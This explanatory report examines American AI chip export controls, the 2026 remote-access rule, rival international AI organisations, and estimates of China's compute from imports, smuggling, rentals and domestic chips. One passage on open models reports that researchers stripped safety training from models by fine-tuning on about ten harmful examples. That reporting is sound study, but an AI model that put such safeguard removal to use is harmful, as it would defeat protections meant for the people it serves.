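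Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by giving Washington certain assurances. Each customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a licence. Large companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. According to the regulations on CustomsMobile, they could then place no more than a quarter of their total AI computing power outside the top tier.

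The middle tier had something close to conditional market access. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving advanced chips and models to destinations willing to accept safety and security measures. BIS (2025) listed mostly security measures, such as protecting data centres against hackers and vetting staff. They did not require a country to regulate its AI developers, whereas the IAIO would.

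Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Companies and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months, according to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts still mattered.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, as operators built data centres there to sell computing power to China. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the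 House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would have given BIS clear authority over such rentals, but it did not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS acted without it, releasing an interim final rule on 16 November that took effect on 19 November. Such a rule binds companies at once, while the agency collects comments and may revise it. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

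The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the access that a data centre outside the United States gives to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that its chips or servers are going to a data centre above the limit.

The limit of about 760 H100s is equivalent to 95 eight-chip servers. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or five of its GB200 racks would also exceed the limit, but four racks would not. Because the limit counts processing power, a Chinese customer gains nothing by buying fewer, faster chips. The limit is low by earlier standards. It is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy in a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above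 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers, at roughly 10 kilowatts each, draw about 1 megawatt.

Suppose an operator in Japan has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another. BIS adds the two together, which gives about 12.7 million TPP, so anyone who sells the operator more chips for this business needs a licence. If the second company rents only 250, the total is 11.9 million, which is below the limit. Replacing those 750 H100s with B200s would put the total back over it.

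Smaller data centres may still fall under an older rule. BIS now reads its October 2023 controls as requiring a licence whenever one Chinese company remotely uses exported chips that make up more than half of a data centre's computing power. An operator that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to one Chinese company is below 12 million TPP but over the 50 per cent limit.

The 12 million TPP limit can also be reached across "linked data centers", separate sites that share work over a network. Indirect access counts too. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying this includes a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. On a literal reading, a European developer with Chinese clients could push its data centre over the limit.

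But the rule has no effect on data centres inside the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This could help Chinese online shops and social media companies. BIS will review applications for other uses case by case, but has not said what it will consider.

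A chip seller must now check its customer's customers. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's own screening records, including whether people or companies in the arms-embargoed countries own or control any of the tenants. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a seller that does not need a licence must still warn the buyer that a later change of use could require one.

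Operators need authorisation for chips they already have because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a forbidden use as a transfer. This applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and American operators abroad are not exempt. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

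BIS also requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. This brings the number of covered countries to about 45, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. Recipients headquartered in America are exempt if their supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, although the limit on serving Chinese customers applies to both.

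The table combines these requirements with the review policies that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review describe.

| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some less powerful chips to China and Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for recipients with American headquarters | Case by case |
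| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless every recipient is on an approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries covered before November 2026 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Data centres abroad that exceed the 12 million TPP limit | Yes, in any country | Case by case |

**Duties on chip fabricators.** A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign plant to make it. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips, unless the plant that makes them or the company that packages and tests them can show otherwise. BIS (2026) describes three ways to do so, which depended on a designer approved by BIS, an approved packaging company, or a designer that met set criteria to count as "authorized".

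The November rule narrows these routes for designers from the covered countries, who now generally have to be approved or authorised themselves. If a controlled chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, the plant also needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption. This looks like a damaging side effect, because Israel is an American ally and the aim was to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips.

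The November rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, its quotas, its control on model weights and most of the related exceptions. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule, so an advanced chip remains under American jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server. The Diffusion Rule would have capped Brazil's chip imports. Brazil now has no fixed cap, but BIS can examine most shipments and ask who will use the chips.

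BIS's legal authority is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act covers goods, software and technology, and BIS had supported a new law on remote access, which suggests it doubted that the Act was enough. A court could accept that BIS may attach conditions to chips it licenses but reject a general power over rentals. BIS also claims that its 50 per cent test has applied since 2023 and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past deals contestable. On 3 December 2026, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule in its November form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

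### Whether a targeted country can qualify

IAIO certification and the Secure Chips Agreement would in principle let China qualify for chips by meeting a safety standard. The American controls, by contrast, place China in the most restricted group because of an arms embargo, and it would stay there even if it licensed every AI developer on its territory and admitted inspectors. BIS does judge some transactions involving Chinese companies case by case, including H200 sales, but it does not ask China to regulate its AI developers in return.

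Other countries have more room to improve their position. When BIS reviews a shipment to Malaysia, it considers how good the country's export controls are and how well its officials work with American ones. Malaysia can hope for easier licences if it tracks its chips and stops smugglers. BIS may lower Malaysia's export status if the country tolerates evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). This is conditional access, but the condition is helping to keep chips from China.

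Supporters of denial have a reasonable argument for giving China no way to qualify for chips. A safety certificate for civilian AI would not address the main concern of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is the Chinese military. An exporter also cannot recall a chip if the buyer breaks its promises, and the chip will keep working for years. People who fear accidents or terrorism have more reason to accept a certificate, since careful regulation in China would reduce the risk of both.

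Denial also doesn't settle how the United States should use its lead. If the United States only wants to be stronger than China, the controls have to last as long as the rivalry. Some supporters instead hope to use the lead to bargain for a later agreement on AI. They would then have to name terms on which China could buy chips again, which would turn their policy into conditional market access.

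## The case against restricting trade

Opponents of trade restrictions want different things. Nvidia and some American officials want other countries to run their AI on American chips. Supporters of open models want anyone to be able to download a capable model and adapt it. China and many developing countries want a say in the rules and a supply of technology that the United States cannot cut off. Nvidia and these officials hope to create the dependence that those countries are trying to escape, so someone who accepts one argument against restrictions may have good reason to reject another.

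### Selling to keep buyers dependent

A company that buys AI chips also commits itself to the software written for them, because its engineers learn the maker's programming tools and would have to rewrite and retest their code to switch brands. Each sale makes the next one easier and encourages outside developers to write for the same chips. If a government forbids the sale, the customer buys from a competitor and its engineers learn that competitor's tools instead.

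Nvidia makes this argument about its own business. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek news report, the company wrote in its annual report that by the end of its 2026 financial year it could effectively no longer compete in China's market for data-centre computing, and that its exclusion had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, says the company earned $12–15 billion in 2024 from the H20, a chip it designed to comply with the controls on China.

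Some American officials reason similarly. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule stifled innovation, harmed diplomatic relations and put American firms at a disadvantage. That July, President Trump ordered the department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes efforts to build friendly technology networks abroad as a "promote" track in American policy, which has run alongside the "protect" track of export controls since 2018. According to Brookings, the aim of allowing H200 sales to China is to get Chinese companies "hooked on less powerful Nvidia chips" so that they don't bother to develop their own.

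A hypothetical example shows what has to be true for this argument to hold. If country A sells country B 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, B's own chip industry has few customers and makes only 50,000 a year. If A refuses to sell, B's industry makes 200,000 in the first year and doubles its output every year after.

| Chips B has added after | A sells | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 million | 0.6 million |
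| 3 years | 1.65 million | 1.4 million |
| 4 years | 2.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 5 years | 2.75 million | 6.2 million |

Refusing to sell holds B back for three years, but after five years B has more than twice as many chips as it would have had if A had sold to it. However, if B's government subsidises its chip industry so heavily that output doubles every year whatever A does, A's sales add to B's total, which reaches 8.7 million chips after five years.

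The dependence argument therefore needs evidence that access to foreign chips slows a buyer's own industry. Its strength also depends on how soon AI will become decisive. Brookings quotes the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who wrote that the Diffusion Rule's terms looked "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years". Someone who expects that timeline may accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now.

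The recent evidence from China is hard to interpret. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025. The Commerce Department blocked the chip that April, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and in July the department said it would grant licences. But Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Washington also approved sales of the H200 to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not sold them any. Brookings concludes that Beijing no longer regards American chip companies as reliable and that the United States has permanently lost the Chinese market.

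But the same commentary also cites a case in which China built a competitor without an American embargo to provoke it. In the early 2000s it kept Visa and MasterCard out of its domestic payments market and accepted worse service while its own network, China UnionPay, caught up. If Beijing protects industries it considers strategic with or without an embargo, selling it more chips might have done little to stop it building a competitor.

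The H20 episode also shows a weakness in using dependence as leverage. A supplier has influence over a customer because it could stop selling, but a customer that has been cut off once will look for another supplier. Supporters of restrictions add that buyers can use the chips to train models right away. Brookings itself says that limited computing power has left Chinese models months behind American ones, although it doubts that a few months matter much to business users.

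The argument is probably stronger for countries that have no plans to build their own chips. Lee expected countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier to turn to increasingly capable Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani 2026) also lists India and the Gulf states among the suppliers expanding their offers to developing countries. But a government can switch only if those suppliers have enough good chips to sell abroad, which depends largely on how many China can make beyond its own needs.

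Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint, because of smuggling and more efficient algorithms, and that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for allies to plan. It still recommends that the United States and its partners combine limits on computing power with checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, and for what.

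Companies also stand to gain from export restrictions. Huawei gains Chinese customers when Nvidia cannot sell to them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing, which is one reason they might prefer American chips. Brookings discloses that Google, which designs AI chips and sells AI models, is one of its donors, and says that donations do not influence its authors' conclusions.

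### Open models and wide access

Supporters of openness object most to restrictions on models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can study how it works instead of only sending it questions, and small companies can build products on it without depending on a few large suppliers. Defenders, such as a hospital's security staff, can run the model on their own computers to look for weaknesses without sending details of their network to a foreign company.

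Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access can move risks elsewhere instead of reducing them. People who cannot use a monitored service may turn to a less careful provider or run a model where nobody can observe them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also stresses how few countries have another way to obtain advanced AI. He cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, only 30 of which offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Other countries can often still run a smaller open-weight model on an ordinary server.

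Some of his evidence for this displacement is weak. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But an office worker can open a banned website much more easily than a weapons laboratory can obtain thousands of chips.

His evidence on safeguards is stronger. Researchers compromised the safety training of an open-weight model and a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning them (training them a little further) on as few as ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Keeping weights secret therefore does not protect a model if the developer sells fine-tuning. Supporters of restrictions can reply that a developer can monitor its customers and cut them off, but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

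The argument for openness depends on how much an open model adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, and on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The answer may differ between cyber-security and biology, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly against a new pathogen. Useful evidence would include attacks that needed an open model, the time defenders take to fix weaknesses found with such models, and trials of how much a model helps beginners with dangerous biology. A government that accepted the argument for cyber-security could still restrict models that give substantial help with biological weapons.

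To govern open models, Gomes proposes that chips record and verify large training runs and limit the computing available to unverified work, under an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. These features would be similar to the security features in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. The proposal would also need some trade restriction, because buyers could otherwise easily avoid the features by getting new chips without them. Chips already in use without the features would be a problem for years.

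Companies on both sides have a financial stake in the policy. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity signed an open letter defending open-weight AI in July 2026, and that 179 start-ups asked the White House to preserve access to Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. The start-ups save money because models from leading Chinese developers cost roughly 60 to 90 per cent less to use than their top American equivalents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter restrictions, warning that Chinese models could give China military superiority or help with biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so tighter restrictions would also protect it from cheaper competitors.

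### Who gets to have advanced AI

Critics of supplier clubs, like critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, object that a few countries decide what the rest may have. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* cites a 2024 report in which a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Taking part in such initiatives may not be enough either. Nearly 90 countries and organisations signed a declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026, but CircleID's *AI* criticises it for including no technology transfer and no binding obligations.

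China has built an organisation around this complaint. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Venezuela and Serbia among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed. The next day, President Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets this as a rebuke to American policy. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement through its national procedures, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

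Before the agreement was open for signature, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its design with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. They scored how strongly each one's founding text emphasised seven groups of principles, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

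Guey and colleagues found no existing international body that was open to any sovereign state, applied no test of political values, and centred its agenda on development. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. These scores compare stated aims, so they cannot show how WAICO will behave.

WAICO works quite differently from the certification schemes Trager and Belfield propose. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that joining does not affect a country's dealings with others or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. WAICO's priorities are training and technical cooperation, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's role. Joining is therefore easy, but members have no way to press one another to adopt safety rules.

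WAICO's material benefits are modest so far. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Even if only the other 37 founding members shared them, each would get about 27 a year. Daily Sabah notes that WAICO still had no budget mechanism or binding standards. It could still help Chinese companies find customers, and China would benefit directly if the fairness complaint led Washington to relax its chip controls.

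Open membership also brings in states that supporters of non-proliferation particularly want to exclude. At WAICO's first summit, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official called for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to computing power and AI models for all countries. No non-proliferation policy could accept that in full, because it would mean never refusing anyone a dangerous capability. The narrower complaint that suppliers refuse countries that pose little danger, or refuse them for political reasons, is harder to dismiss. Licence decisions could test that claim. If Brazil and Malaysia adopt good safeguards and still wait years for chips while less careful American allies get them quickly, the critics will have a strong case.

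Washington launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. It had 24 members by August 2026, including the European Union, according to AI Central. E-International Relations' *Between Pax Silica and WAICO* reports that Washington has signalled members should not join overlapping initiatives, although Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Argentina and Chile are in Pax Silica, while Brazil chose WAICO.

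Supporters of conditional access could answer the fairness complaint by sharing computing power with countries that comply. Trager and colleagues want safe AI technology to reach poorer members, and Gomes suggests that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users within view of auditors. If members gave 100 poorer countries the use of 500 H100s each, the chips would cost about $1.6 billion at the 2025 price, before buildings and electricity. At 40 per cent of peak speed, each country's 500 chips would take about two months to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than three years to complete one the size of GPT-4's. The chips would be enough to adapt models to local languages and run them for public services, but not to compete at the frontier.

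Members would have to decide whether to send the chips abroad or provide access to them in their own data centres. Remote access would let members stop a dangerous training run, but also let them cut a country off over an unrelated dispute. Sending the chips would give the recipient more independence and make misuse harder to stop. A government that mainly lacks computing power might accept either offer, but one that objects to other countries writing the rules would also want a vote on when members could withdraw access.

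## How much computing power chip controls have withheld

The arguments for and against denial both depend on how much compute Chinese companies have obtained despite the controls. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up four sources and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

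| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales | Unclear how many early chips went to China |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Simulation based on known smuggling | Nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known rentals, scaled up for unknown ones | Cloud companies do not disclose their Chinese customers |
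| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and estimated shipments | Chips may perform worse than their specifications |

### Lawful imports

Chinese companies bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before October 2022. They then bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower links, in the year before BIS restricted those too. Nvidia then sold China nearly 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. By ChinaTalk's figures, about 86 per cent of the advanced compute that China lawfully bought arrived after the first controls.

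This is the most reliable of the four estimates, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Converting the chips to H100 equivalents is a bigger problem than counting them. By arithmetic speed, 1.5 million H20s equal only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. The total therefore understates how many users these chips can serve.

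### Diverted chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. Epoch used two methods, one starting from chips that left lawful supply chains and the other from chips on sale in China.

Epoch collected indictments and press investigations covering diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch thinks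 it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

Epoch then scaled the figure up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and this uncertainty accounts for much of the range in its estimate. If known cases accounted for 150,000 H100-equivalents in China, an 80 per cent detection rate would imply a total of about 190,000, and a 10 per cent rate would imply 1.5 million.

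For the second method, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

The two results agree fairly well but are not fully independent. Some smuggling cases appear in both calculations. Epoch also averaged random draws from the two, which treated their errors as unrelated and so narrowed the range. Both Epoch and ChinaTalk borrowed from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

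Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, but a gap this large makes very low estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

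### Remote access

Rented computing power is the hardest source to count, even though renting was lawful for most of this period and companies had less reason to hide it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, that is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, and it would take 27 such deals to reach ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk started from known and reported projects. The most important of these was a cluster for ByteDance at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects.

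*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of US compute. The lower bound comes from reported rentals, and the upper bound is all the compute on the commercial rental market minus what American frontier developers use. King thinks the real figure is probably near the lower bound.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. ChinaTalk said in April that the delay in sending data over long distances would probably prevent such runs, but Jacobs, citing the Financial Times, reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that both companies were already training their latest models in Southeast Asia.

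In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for frontier training. This implies a Chinese total of roughly 6 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million in October, with about 1 million rented, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report. IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million of a total 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

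The November rule on remote access could change that forecast. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 per cent of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would gain the United States about six months. Enforcement may stop less than half. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, which could claim the rule's exemption for recommender systems.

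### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounts for about 78 per cent of ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-made compute, with 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the more powerful 910C. ChinaTalk converted the chips to H100-equivalents using official specifications, which put a 910C at about 77 per cent of an H100. Its performance may be lower in practice. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that a 910C delivers 60 per cent of an H100's performance. At that rate, the 910Cs would add 390,000 H100-equivalents to the total instead of 499,000.

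Many of these chips may not be Chinese-made. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC violated the controls by making nearly 3 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) says that Huawei probably obtained them through a front company, Sophgo. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so all the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million dies, and TSMC could have supplied them all. McGuire also thinks SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, may have made few or none of them.

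McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025 and then expanded quickly, its new chips would supply only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Later estimates are similar. ServerNews reports that Epoch expects less than 4 per cent for 2026. Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as the United States. Cottier, of Epoch, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

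These percentages measure how far Huawei is from replacing Nvidia in the world market, which is harder than supplying China. They also depend on Huawei's plans. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to outperform the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei said that a version of the 960 for training would be available in the first quarter of 2027. Huawei has not yet shown that it can make the chip in large numbers.

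### What China might have had without the controls

A companion article by ChinaTalk provides a rough check on the Chinese total. It estimated how much compute China needs to train its models and serve their users, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is weak evidence for the total because the estimate depends heavily on assumed utilisation. ChinaTalk calculated a minimum of 558,000 and then assumed that China uses only 20 per cent of its capacity on average. At 40 per cent, the estimate would be 1.4 million.

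The other check is China's own statistics. *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (ServerNews, 2026) reports an official figure of more than 2,450 exaflops of AI compute at the end of July 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.5 million H100s, compared with IFP's estimate of 3.6 million without the rented chips. Either IFP's estimate is too high or the official count leaves something out, perhaps smuggled chips.

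Any estimate of what the controls withheld also depends on a guess about how much China would have bought without them. McGuire says that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese companies had bought 20 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, they would own about 4 million. If Epoch's figure for smuggling is right, they had about 1.1 million foreign H100-equivalents inside China in early 2026 and rented another million. On this assumption, the controls stopped Chinese companies from owning nearly three-quarters of the foreign computing power they would have bought, but with rentals they could still use slightly more than half of that amount.

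The controls look weaker if Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips anyway. According to McGuire, American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. At that ratio, China's share would be one-eighth, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and the 2.15 million it owned or rented would be 86 per cent of what it wanted. But, as McGuire argues, Chinese companies spend less partly because they cannot buy the chips, so their true demand is probably higher. Until late 2026, then, the controls restricted China's ownership of chips much more than its use of them.

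### The H200 episode

BIS's licensing rule of 13 January 2026 made H200 sales to China possible. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written before the rule, called the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Chinese companies could make.

CNAS estimated that the rule's cap, half of American sales, would allow exports equivalent to 890,000 H200s. It assumed that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide and added AMD's comparable MI325X, equivalent to another 97,000 H200s. About 85 per cent of the total, or nearly 1.8 million, would have gone to American buyers. Total exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS also licensed the other chips that the rule covers. The administration can also change the limit at any time.

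The US government collects its 25 per cent fee as an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The rule requires the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, to pass through an American laboratory for testing, and they incur the tariff when they enter the country.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculated that 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline. This baseline cannot be all the compute China has. The percentage implies a baseline of about 356,000 chips, which is close to the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS estimated China would produce in 2026. ChinaTalk counted roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and 890,000 H200s would increase that total by about half. The 890,000 chips would still outnumber all the advanced chips China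 had lawfully imported since 2020.

CNAS reports that Chinese customs officials told agents the H200 could not enter the country, while the government told companies not to buy it "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and research. CNAS thinks the ambiguity gave Beijing bargaining power and kept up demand for Huawei's chips. McGuire had also interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic.

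King reports a limit of 75,000 chips per customer, so the ten approved Chinese buyers could buy up to 750,000 in total. As of mid-May 2026, they had received none. Any deliveries later in the year would add to the 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports.

The companies seem to have wanted the chips. According to ChinaTalk, the House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, so the companies could not install those chips abroad in 2026. Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from importing H200s that year, so at least some of China's shortage was Beijing's choice and not the result of American controls.

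### Whether the controls hastened Chinese chipmaking

ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, claims that the controls have accelerated China's efforts to catch up in chipmaking. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's "whole-of-nation effort" to become independent of Western suppliers. Their best example is Huawei, which developed its own technology after the United States cut it off from American technology in 2019. In 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Brookings considers the phone fully competitive with American products.

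Some of this progress began before the AI controls. ITIF itself notes that TSMC was making Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the United States restricted AI chips. Huawei could already design an AI chip but lacked a Chinese plant to manufacture it, and the embargo gave the company a strong reason to find one.

Blocking Nvidia's chip sales also sends customers to Huawei, but blocking ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to SMIC makes it harder for Huawei to fill their orders. McGuire says SMIC cannot make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, a process that Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020.

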